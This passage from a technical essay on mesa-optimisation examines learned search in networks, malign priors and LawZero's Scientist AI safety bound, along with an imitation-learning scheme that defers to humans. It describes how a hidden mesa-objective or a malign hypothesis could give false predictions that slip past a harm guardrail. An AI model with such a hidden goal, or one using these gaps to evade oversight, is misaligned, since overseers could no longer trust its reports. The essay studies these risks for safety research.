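There are also reasons to expect less search. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless, so training may never reach a complete one. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that the point about short descriptions is weak for modern networks, which do a fixed amount of computation and face little pressure to be compact. It concludes that search is much less likely than people commonly believe, but admits that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours.

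### What the search would be for

None of these conditions determines the criterion that a learned search would use. Hubinger and colleagues describe the connection between the two objectives as follows:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π_θ is the behaviour that scores best on the mesa-objective those weights encode. Training compares behaviours only by their base scores, so it can't distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If training rewards a lit lamp, a network that maximises button presses will do exactly as well as one that maximises light.

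Something similar could happen in an inference network. Suppose a network trains on sets of five distance readings from the same spot, and in one set in a million a fault adds 20 metres to one reading. The network might learn to search for the distance with the smallest total squared error, which is the right criterion for all the other sets. Given readings of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 24.0 metres, its estimate would be 8 metres. The exact posterior would be concentrated near 4 metres, because a one-in-a-million fault is far more probable than an ordinary measurement error that large.

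By the 2019 definitions, this network is a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimiser, since it searches competently using a criterion that differs from the base objective. But its criterion measures only how well an answer fits the readings, and its errors fall wherever faults occur. A dangerous criterion would refer to what happens after someone uses the answer, such as whether a vehicle turns left. A network with that criterion could give correct answers throughout training, so a low loss would not rule it out. The loss alone doesn't show that training would produce such a network, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that suitable training would not.

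### Writing the optimiser by hand

If a network needs to search, people can write the search algorithm by hand and leave only the objective to training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this would reduce the pressure on the network to learn a search algorithm of its own. At the time of their paper, the strongest chess and Go programs already worked in a similar way, combining a hand-written tree search with a network's learned evaluations.

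Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, built an optimiser into a single layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Their "mesa-layer" finds the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σ ‖v_t − Φ·k_t‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

where each k_t is an input and v_t is the corresponding target. The second term keeps Φ small. An ordinary network would need many layers to approximate this answer, while the mesa-layer calculates it exactly in one step. *MesaNet* (2025) applies the idea to language models, including some with 400 million parameters.

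When Hubinger and colleagues' paper appeared online, a reader asked how hard-coding the optimiser would help, since the danger comes from a wrong objective. The designers of the mesa-layer, for example, wrote its least-squares criterion, but training determines the inputs and targets, and therefore what the layer fits. The reply to the reader was that people would at least know where to find the objective and could train it directly toward a chosen target, whereas in a fully learned optimiser nobody knows which weights represent it.

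Hubinger and colleagues accept part of the objection. If a learned component predicts the base objective and a hand-written optimiser acts on its predictions, training rewards accurate predictions even when inaccurate ones would have led to better behaviour. This removes one source of misalignment, but the training data still don't determine what the component will predict in unfamiliar situations, where a powerful optimiser could do the most damage with a mistaken objective.

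### Rich spaces and powerful searches

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski argues that a powerful search over a rich space may keep some malign candidates. The argument applies whether the candidates are networks or explanations, and it doesn't depend on any particular account of how a mesa-optimiser develops.

To see how selection could matter, suppose that one possible network in 10^15 is malign, that one in ten malign networks scores well enough to survive training, and that one in 10^12 of all networks does. Malign networks then make up one in 10,000 of the survivors. The numbers are invented, and training doesn't choose among the survivors at random, so the calculation shows only that the rarity of malign networks among all possible networks gives little assurance that training won't produce one.

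Demski's main complaint is that nobody can prove that malign survivors are absent or negligibly rare. Demski argues that a flaw in one story about how mesa-optimisers arise doesn't prove that they won't arise another way. This is a reply to people who accept that systems trained on rewards might develop their own goals, but think that systems trained only to predict won't. The reply applies to amortised inference because an inference network is trained only to predict.

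One possible remedy is to penalise long descriptions, on the theory that a malign network needs everything an honest one has plus a goal. Demski points out that even a very good preference for simplicity implies only that one of the shortest explanations is right, not necessarily the shortest. No one knows how to prove a minimum length for malign solutions, either. As with the universal prior, an honest predictor of text already has to describe goals and plans, so a malign one may need little extra. The penalty looks more useful for a network that locates objects on tracks, because describing people or its own training wouldn't improve its predictions.

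Another remedy is to penalise running time, since a search takes time. This might favour a table of stored answers, which cannot contain a planner. But a table for 100-bit inputs needs about 10^30 entries, so if the penalty is on the number of logic gates in a circuit, a clever algorithm will need fewer than the table. Many textbook AI algorithms exist to avoid this exponential growth. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could never be a mesa-optimiser. Demski reports that Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy later proposed counterexamples, though these may depend on the definitions.

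A harsher penalty doesn't clearly work either. A human brain has roughly the same processing power available for each output, so its total computation grows in proportion to the length of what it produces. Every program's running time grows at least that fast, because producing each output takes time. A limit on how fast running time may grow with output length therefore can't exclude human-like intelligence without excluding all long outputs.

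A penalty on running time could make mesa-optimisers rarer, but also make those that do arise more likely to pursue a convenient substitute for the real objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that pursuing such a substitute can be much quicker than working out what serves the real objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation.

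Many networks can fit the same training data equally well. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to find some of these networks more often than others, and it acts like a prior over networks. In the discussion below Demski's essay, Hubinger argued that a neural network's inductive bias might be malign even if the universal prior is not, and doubted that the two are closely connected. Demski replied that this would be a strong argument against neural networks and in favour of more direct approximations of the universal prior, but conceded that abandoning current methods would be "giving up a lot".

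Amortised inference therefore involves two priors, one over explanations, such as positions on a track, and one over networks. People write the prior over explanations and can check that it contains nothing malign. The prior over networks is a bias that nobody writes, and there is no comparable way to check it. A hand-written sampler has only the prior over explanations, so in Hubinger's scenario it would be safer wherever it is practical to run. If the universal prior is also malign, a close approximation of it would lose this advantage, but a sampler over positions would keep it.

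### Direct and amortised optimisation

In an essay for Conjecture, Beren Millidge distinguishes direct optimisers, which compute each answer afresh, from amortised optimisers, which apply a learned mapping. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, while an amortised optimiser reproduces the posterior over solutions that its training data imply. Some people expect amortised optimisers to be safer.

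A chess program that searches a tree of moves needs only the rules, and with enough computation it can play in ways nobody has seen. An amortised player has to learn from millions of games and tends to stay close to them. Millidge infers that an amortised system is less likely to change its behaviour suddenly. Extra computation should bring the system closer to the posterior, and so make it safer if the posterior gives little probability to unsafe outcomes. The main remaining risk is that the system generalises badly to unfamiliar inputs.

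Several commenters disputed how much this shows. One pointed out that anything can be described as modelling a distribution, so fitting this description doesn't make a system inherently more benign. Another observed that with enough computation, people might generate training data containing the same unwanted solutions that a direct optimiser would find.

The argument also does not apply well to Bayesian inference. Millidge's mathematical example of direct optimisation is a hand-designed method, a variational fit to one data point. Running that fit or an MCMC chain for longer can improve the approximation, but it doesn't make either method start to pursue effects in the world. A powerful chess search or planner is unpredictable because it selects actions for their results, which a sampler over positions never does.

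Millidge also recognised that an amortised system might contain a direct optimiser if solving the problem afresh is the best way to compute the answer. Millidge considered this difficult for the networks of the time, because one pass through a network has a fixed number of steps and does not support the repeated, branching computation of a tree search. According to the essay, an optimiser could instead form across several passes, with each pass adding information to the text that the next pass takes as input.

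Developers now deliberately train models to do this. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, so the depth of one pass no longer limits the length of its computation. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys methods that use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach language models to search, check their work and decide how much computation to use. One of its examples, Searchformer, first learned to imitate a standard path-finding algorithm and then learned to solve puzzles in fewer steps than the algorithm. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses mathematically how training can produce such a search.

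Fixed depth still limits what an inference network can compute in a single pass, although chess networks show that a single pass leaves room for some lookahead. This limit offers little reassurance about a language model that performs inference by reasoning at length.

### Networks that learned an inference algorithm

Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, and the training loss was the squared prediction error. They proposed that the networks learned to fit a small model to each sequence as it arrived, using gradient descent inside the forward pass.

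Suppose that a sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and that the rule multiplies each number by an unknown factor Φ. The internal objective is then

L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)²

Starting from Φ = 0, three gradient steps of size 0.1 give 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The corresponding predictions for the next number are 4, 6 and 7, and further steps bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer with suitable weights can compute exactly one such step if each position in its input also contains the previous number.

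Ordinary inputs aren't arranged that way, so the theory predicts that trained networks will learn to arrange them. In trained networks, a simple linear readout could recover the previous number almost perfectly from the first layer's output, which confirmed the prediction. When the hidden rule required several past numbers, the first layer passed more of them on.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) supports the theory by proving that a one-layer linear transformer will learn to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if the starting points of the training sequences satisfy a certain condition. The transformer's predictions match the true process only under a stronger condition, so a network can learn an optimiser that still gives the wrong answer. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) also finds that deep transformers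 spread inference over their layers and adapt the procedure to the input.

These networks show that training for prediction alone can produce a mesa-optimiser in the technical sense. The learned objective is the squared error on the numbers in the input, and it does not refer to what anyone will do with the prediction.

### Networks that learned to plan

The clearest evidence of a learned objective about an environment comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine the same kind of network, which runs three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next. It is trained by reinforcement learning, without being programmed to plan, and gets 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing, minus 0.1 per move.

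Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity and predict which way each box would leave each square. The predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route ran into an obstacle, the network replaced it with another. Changing the activity that represented a route also changed the network's moves.

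In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the network's box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so. The researchers found no sign that it compared several complete plans and chose the best, but they had low confidence in this negative result.

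Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimiser to have an internal search that scores options. A network that improves one plan step by step is a borderline case under this definition. *Selection vs Control* objects to restricting optimisation to this kind of search.

The later *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes more of the mechanism. Of the network's 96 internal channels, 59 represent future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Certain connections extend a route one square at a time and also pass a negative signal back from an obstacle to remove the steps that led there. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The researchers conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, and contrast this network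 with transformers that only fit a regression.

The learned objective also differs from the reward. A 30-move route loses one point more than a 20-move route, which is as much as the network gets for placing a box. But the internal values that rank the routes don't depend on length. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take a longer one. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it is a measured difference between a base objective and a mesa-objective.

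The chess program Leela Chess Zero is an example closer to amortised inference. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that its network represents later moves in tactical puzzles and uses these representations to choose the next move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and signs that the network processes several lines of play. The network does this without the external tree search that the full program uses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) shows that learned preferences can override the look-ahead in determining the move.

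Leela builds on AlphaZero, whose network learns to match the moves that a hand-written tree search selects. The network is therefore an amortised version of the slower search, just as an inference network is an amortised version of MCMC. Because the search is designed to find winning moves, a network that copies it well will also tend to choose them. By contrast, a posterior over positions on a track has no such objective for a network to copy.

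### Networks trained only to match a posterior

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained small transformers on problems with known exact posteriors. The networks' uncertainty matched the exact value to within a fraction of a bit. An early layer laid out the possible hypotheses, and later layers eliminated those that didn't fit and refined the probabilities of the rest. When networks trained on hidden Markov model sequences of 20 observations were tested on sequences of 30 and 50, their error grew gradually, with no jump after the twentieth observation. This suggests that they had learned a general procedure they could keep applying.

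Researchers have found similar stages in TabPFN, the network for tables. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes tests on tables in which one column followed the formula a·b + c. The product a·b could be read from the network's middle layers before the final answer appeared. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports an internal representation of how quickly patterns in the data repeat. It developed even when the training prior consisted of decision trees, with no explicitly periodic functions, so a network can develop internal structure that its designers did not put into the prior.

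None of these studies reports an objective about the world, and none is known in any other network trained only to match a posterior. This is weak evidence that none exists, because few people have looked. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to test which internal components of a tabular foundation model cause particular computations. The existing studies also examine how networks calculate their answers on ordinary inputs, so they could all miss a criterion that affects the output only on rare inputs.

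## The case that training toward a posterior does not select for goals

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by a team led by Yoshua Bengio of the nonprofit LawZero, contains the most developed argument that a network trained to match a posterior would be safe. The argument concerns Scientist AI, a system LawZero is still developing. It rests on what training rewards and on how rare dangerous networks are, so it doesn't require inspecting the trained network.

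LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* attributes unintended goals in language models to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then learn through reinforcement to produce results that people reward. Scientist AI would instead learn only to estimate how probable statements are.

### The target

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and outputs a probability, Q(y | x). The correct answer is the posterior P(y | x, D), where D is a fixed set of training data. Bengio and colleagues require a loss J such that

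J(Q) ≥ 0, and J(Q) = 0 only if Q(y | x) = P(y | x, D) for every query

The log loss used in amortised inference comes close to this once its constant entropy term is removed, because only the amortisation error remains. But J must penalise an error on any query, and the log loss leaves out queries that the prior never generates. The log loss also requires simulating data from the prior, which is much harder when the explanations are causal models of the whole world. The paper outlines a structure for J but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

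Before training, another process labels the data. It treats direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and rewrites nearly everything else as a record that somebody made a claim, such as "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward". The Predictor can then give a high probability to the Society having made this statement and a low probability to the statement being true. The labels are meant to let the Predictor learn from people's writing without copying their aims.

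The prior and the data determine the posterior, so no separate aim can influence its answers. But a real Predictor will only approximate the posterior, so the safety argument has to cover imperfect networks.

### The Explainer

For harder questions, the Predictor works with a second learned component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might help to explain the query. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to them. Suppose the query is whether a sensor reading is wrong by more than 10 metres, and the Explainer proposes "the sensor is faulty". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.2, and puts the chance of a large error at 0.6 for a faulty sensor and 0.01 for a working one, the answer is

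0.2·0.6 + 0.8·0.01 = 0.128

With many statements, the system would estimate the sum by sampling whether each one is true and averaging the results.

If the Predictor were exact, this average would be the same whatever the Explainer proposed. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the component that proposes ideas doesn't have to be trustworthy if the one that assigns probabilities is neutral. MCMC tolerates poor proposals for a similar reason, but its acceptance rule uses a prior and likelihood that people wrote. In Scientist AI, a learned network checks the proposals, so the Explainer could distort an answer by proposing statements on which the Predictor errs.

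The Explainer is also used in training. Whenever the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must propose the claim itself as a possible explanation. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, even on subjects where the data contain only opinions.

### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, no training signal depends on the real-world effects of deploying the model's outputs. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes and choosing between saved versions of a network by how accurate their predictions proved after release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then throws the game. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of releasing an answer, as long as training doesn't favour it for bringing about particular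 effects.

Most of the inference networks described earlier satisfy this rule, because they train on simulated data that their answers cannot influence. But the rule covers only a single training run. Later runs may use data that an earlier Predictor affected, and developers may abandon designs whose results they dislike.

Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry. Some swaps of future events, such as relabelling future coin flips, leave the past and every prior probability unchanged. If two networks differ only by such a swap, training must treat them alike. The exact posterior provably has this symmetry, because Bayes' rule calculates it from ratios of prior probabilities, and the swap changes neither those probabilities nor the data.

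In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. It moves right with the probability given by the published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the marker toward position 10 and stay calibrated by forecasting 75% when the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% when it is to the right. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this, because it must forecast 50% at position 0. But it could steer the marker toward 0, since that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped.

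The symmetry therefore rules out only some kinds of steering. It is also a requirement on the training process, so an individual network may still make lopsided errors.

### The bound

The bound applies to a Predictor with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, a hand-written program uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. In LawZero's example, the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that a method of making a deadly toxin would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the program withholds the figure.

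A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit the designers choose. The test uses the exact posterior's probabilities, so a hazard that the posterior misses doesn't count.

Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks' weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. At every step of training,

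Pr(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The proof adds up the bands:

Pr(dangerous) = Σ Pr(B)·Pr(dangerous | B) ≤ Σ Pr(B)·C_bad·R_shell = C_bad·R_shell

where Pr(B) is the probability that the trained network is in band B, and these probabilities sum to one.

If R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁶. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1 and gives no information.

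R_shell compares equally accurate networks, so it is not enough for dangerous networks to be rare among all random ones. In the earlier invented example, one in 10,000 of the networks that scored well was malign, so R_shell would have to be at least about that large.

### What the proof leaves open

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is simple algebra once one accepts a limit on C_bad. They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence-invariant training, which the proof itself does not use, and they argue separately and informally that R_shell is small. They have not proved either claim for a specific harm. They also leave open exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

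Another assumption is that the exact posterior would be safe with the guardrail. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small risks can accumulate. Suppose 1,000 released answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, just under the threshold, and the increases add up. The odds are then about 22,000 times higher, enough to turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. If the exact posterior failed in this way, most networks close to it would probably fail too, and R_shell would be near 1.

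The paper has a fallback result that does not involve C_bad. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. The result gives no protection against dangerous networks that training produces before the Predictor reaches the posterior.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates the rarity argument with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good, and winning takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200.

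The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming a user takes 100 wrongly approved messages, so that harming 100 users takes 10,000, and that 1% of networks at a given loss would make any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, only one network in 10^20,000 would make all of them.

This figure assumes independence, which the theorem does not require. If one network in a million has a single flaw that causes all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous networks is at least 10⁻⁶.

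Such a flaw could be simple. For example, a Predictor might answer ordinary questions well but ignore any statement in a query that an answer was released. It would give the same probability of harm with and without the release, so the predicted increase would always be zero and a guardrail with any threshold above zero would let every answer through. Training would penalise this flaw, but perhaps not by much. If it adds 0.1 nats to the loss on 1% of the training queries, the average loss rises by only 0.001 nats. Fornasiere and colleagues describe accurate answers to hypothetical questions about the Predictor's own outputs as an open problem.

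An appendix to the 2026 paper uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. It treats a network's errors as a vector in a space with very many dimensions, roughly one for each query. Networks with the same loss have error vectors of similar length, and a network is dangerous if a large enough share of its vector's squared length lies in the few dimensions that matter for the harm. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter, and that the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. On average, 1% of a vector's squared length lies in those 100 dimensions, and the share of networks for which it reaches 5% is below 10^−89.

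This number depends on errors being spread evenly. If real networks' errors lay mostly in 200 directions, 10 of which mattered, the average would already be 5%, and about 45% of networks would reach 5%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the estimate can fail in this way. Hülskamp and colleagues found that a tenth of inputs accounted for most of the divergence between a trained network and MCMC, which gives some reason to expect uneven errors.

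### Why training might not favour them

The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training identifies dangerous networks, so training can favour them only by accident. It responds to features such as gradient size and the curvature of the loss. But suppose that one in a billion networks at a given loss is dangerous, while one in a thousand is dangerous among those in unusually flat regions. If training ends up only in flat regions, it increases the dangerous share a millionfold.

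Accidents of this kind could happen even with the track sensor. Readings just above 100 metres matter for a vehicle near the end of the track, but they are rare in training, so the network may be inaccurate on them. It would then make dangerous errors more often than expected by chance, even without having an objective.

The appendix combines the two arguments into a bound for each band:

Pr(dangerous | B) ≤ exp(K + K_μ + log N − d·Ψ)

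K measures how much the features that training responds to can favour dangerous networks, and K_μ measures how far random initialisation departs from an even spread. N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm, and d·Ψ is the geometric rarity, which is about 206 in the example with 10,000 directions.

Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to grow with the number of directions that matter, which is 100 here, rather than with the total number of directions. That would make both much smaller, but they might still not be small enough. If K and log N were each 100 and K_μ were zero, the bound would be about 0.2%, far above 10^−89.

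### Gradient descent and random networks

Gradient descent changes a single network step by step, rather than drawing networks at random and keeping the good ones. The theorem can still apply, because one can describe the results of training as a reweighting of random networks, provided that training never produces a kind of network that random initialisation could not. The appendix also assumes that the reweighting depends only on the features that training responds to. Neither assumption limits how extreme the reweighting can be.

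Bengio said in an interview recorded by 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only with incredible luck. That is too simple, because training exists to produce abilities that random networks lack. Transformers trained only to predict sequences learned to run gradient descent internally, even though no term in the loss specified this. Training produces such an algorithm because it improves the predictions, whereas a dangerous pattern of errors makes them worse. So the argument that a danger could arise only by luck is strongest for dangers that come with no useful ability, and weaker for those that are a side effect of one.

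Bengio also said that injecting noise into training would help secure the guarantees. The paper, published that July, says the effect of noise on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study.

### Coordination from a learned optimiser

A learned optimiser could produce thousands of coordinated errors from a single mechanism. Suppose that predicting people well requires a model of how they plan, so that nearly every accurate Predictor contains planning machinery. To be dangerous, a Predictor then needs only a goal and a way for the machinery to affect its answers. If specifying these takes 50 bits, about one accurate network in 10^15 would have them by chance, and with a C_bad of 1,000 the bound is about 10^−12. If it takes only 10 bits, as in Demski's example of a short string that turns an honest program malign, about one network in 1,000 would have them, and the bound is about 1,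 which rules nothing out.

These figures are as speculative as the 10^−20,000 for the chatbot. The enormous difference between them comes from counting the parts of a mechanism instead of the errors it causes.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the pattern of errors must be rare whatever causes it. They argue that a hidden optimiser would have to either reveal itself in the Explainer's statements or produce a consistent set of wrong probabilities, which the loss penalises. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which should make long-running plans harder.

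These replies are only partly convincing. A network doesn't need memory to be consistent, because the same weights answer every query. The penalty may also be tiny if the errors occur only on rare queries. The paper requires questions about harm to make up a minimum share of training, but any particular question may still get little weight.

Reading the explanations would not always expose an optimiser either. The paper claims only a partial solution to "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents, because some internal representations may be impossible to put into words. An optimiser that relied on these could be missing from the explanations entirely, and the rarity argument would then be the only reason to think it unlikely.

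### If the posterior itself is harmful

The argument uses the posterior as the standard of safety, so it does not rule out harm from the posterior itself. The paper leaves out cases where someone has manipulated the prior or the data, or where the data are too limited to reveal a hazard.

A related problem is the malign-prior argument, which applies to broad priors that favour short descriptions and allow computer programs of any length. Bengio and colleagues propose such a prior. They reply that people could detect a malicious agent in the posterior by asking for explanations. They add that a posterior that gave such an agent significant probability would also predict the harm it causes, and the guardrail would then withhold the answer.

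This is a good reply if the hypothesis predicts the agent's actions correctly. But a malign hypothesis of the kind Christiano described makes a false prediction at the critical moment, and that prediction could be that no harm will follow. Suppose it gives harm a probability of 0.001 with or without a release, while the honest hypothesis gives 0.001 without a release and 0.5 with one. If the malign hypothesis has 60% of the posterior, the overall probability of harm after a release is still 0.2, and a reasonable guardrail would withhold the answer. If it has 99.99%, the probability is 0.00105, and the guardrail would probably let the answer through.

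LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also does not cover deliberate misuse, attacks on the system through its inputs, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It therefore calls its result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

### Objections to the wider proposal

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which criticises an earlier version of the proposal, argues that honest answers can still lead to dangerous agents. For example, the system might answer a question about how to cure cancer with a plan that involves building an agent. Similarly, a network that rates chess moves becomes a player if someone makes the moves it rates highest. The guardrail is meant to withhold such a plan if releasing it would be too risky, but the theorem doesn't cover the safety of agents that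 people build from the answers.

In these cases people choose the goal, whereas a network with a goal of its own might give false answers to achieve it. This distinction would matter less if someone ran the Predictor in an automatic loop that carried out whichever action it rated most likely to succeed.

The same essay objects that a system can't learn causes without acting, because correlations fit many causal explanations. Bengio and colleagues assume that the training data, which include experimental results, eventually contain enough information about causes. They also allow hand-written code outside the Predictor to run searches and use tools. If the data don't settle a question, the posterior should remain uncertain, which makes the Predictor less useful but not malign.

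Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, says that critics also doubt the method would be as technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

### Measuring the two factors

The paper reports no experiments and says that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be calculated directly in practice. It suggests training many networks, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be weak evidence for it. If 1,000 randomly chosen networks in a group include no dangerous ones, the share could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion networks. They would also have to be random networks that happened to have a low loss, which ordinary training doesn't produce.

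C_bad may be easier to study on a small scale. Researchers could define a harmless stand-in for danger, such as a particular set of wrong answers, and test whether gradients or curvature predict which of the networks with equal loss have it. If they predict it well, training could greatly increase the share of such networks. Poor prediction would be encouraging, but the result might not carry over to a Predictor that models people.

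The first versions of Scientist AI may not test the theorem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio expected early systems to fall short of the conditions the mathematics requires, and suggested fine-tuning existing models for small-scale demonstrations. The rarity argument depends on the network starting from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from a language model with whatever goals it has already learned from people.

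## Error bounds and agreement among hypotheses

The case for Scientist AI depends on how rare dangerous networks are, and nobody can yet measure that. Another kind of protection is designed for the case where some hypotheses may be malign, and prevents them from determining any action on their own. The inference procedure keeps the most probable hypotheses, acts only as far as they agree, and otherwise requests human input. This requires explicit hypotheses with explicit probabilities, which hand-designed inference can provide and a trained network usually can't.

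In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) turned this idea into an algorithm and proved limits on what can go wrong.

### An imitator that asks for help

In imitation learning, a program (the imitator) learns to act as a person (the demonstrator) would. Earlier proofs covered only environments that restart, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues allow an environment that never restarts, so one mistake can change everything that follows. The imitator learns as it acts and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

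The imitator's hypotheses are models of the demonstrator. Each model gives every possible action a probability, which may depend on the whole history so far. The class of models can be very large, for example every program that calculates such probabilities in linear time, with the prior halving for each extra bit of program length. The imitator updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions the demonstrator chose.

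At each step, the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …, and keeps model n if

wₙ ≥ α·(w₁ + … + wₙ)

where α is a small number that people choose. A smaller α keeps more models. The imitator then takes an action unaided with the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it, and asks with the probability left over:

P(take a unaided) = min m(a), over the leading models m

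θ = P(ask) = 1 − Σ P(take a unaided), summed over all actions a

Suppose a vehicle must turn left or right, and the two leading models assign probabilities of 80% and 50% to turning left. The imitator turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 20%, and asks the demonstrator with probability 30%. If the first model is the true one, the vehicle turns right 26% of the time (20% from the imitator, plus a fifth of the 30% decided by the demonstrator), compared with 20% if the demonstrator made every decision.

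As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action without asking. A malign model can only lower that probability, which makes the imitator ask the demonstrator more often. Counting the decisions it hands back, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's own, or 1.3 times in the example, so an action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

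### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume realisability, meaning that the class contains the demonstrator's exact policy with prior weight w above zero. The probability that the imitator ever drops the true model is then at most α/w.

This holds because a wrong model can gain on the true one only by luck. Suppose the true model gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a wrong model gives each 0.5. The first action multiplies the wrong model's odds by 0.625 and the second by 2.5. The average factor is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, so the odds don't rise on average. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a one-in-c chance of ever growing c-fold. If w is 10⁻⁶ and α is 10⁻⁹, the combined odds of the wrong models would have to grow about a thousandfold to exclude the true model, so the chance of excluding it is at most one in 1,000.

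An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless, so Cohen and colleagues also limit how often it asks. If |A| is the number of possible actions and θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum over all time is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking altogether.

Their last theorem concerns bad events. Each step can multiply an event's probability by up to 1 + θ, and these factors compound over a long run. Because θ shrinks, they compound slowly enough for the theorem to limit the event's probability under the imitator over a fixed period. This limit falls towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, though much more slowly. The theorem covers only runs in which the true model stays among the leading ones, and it requires the environment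 and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

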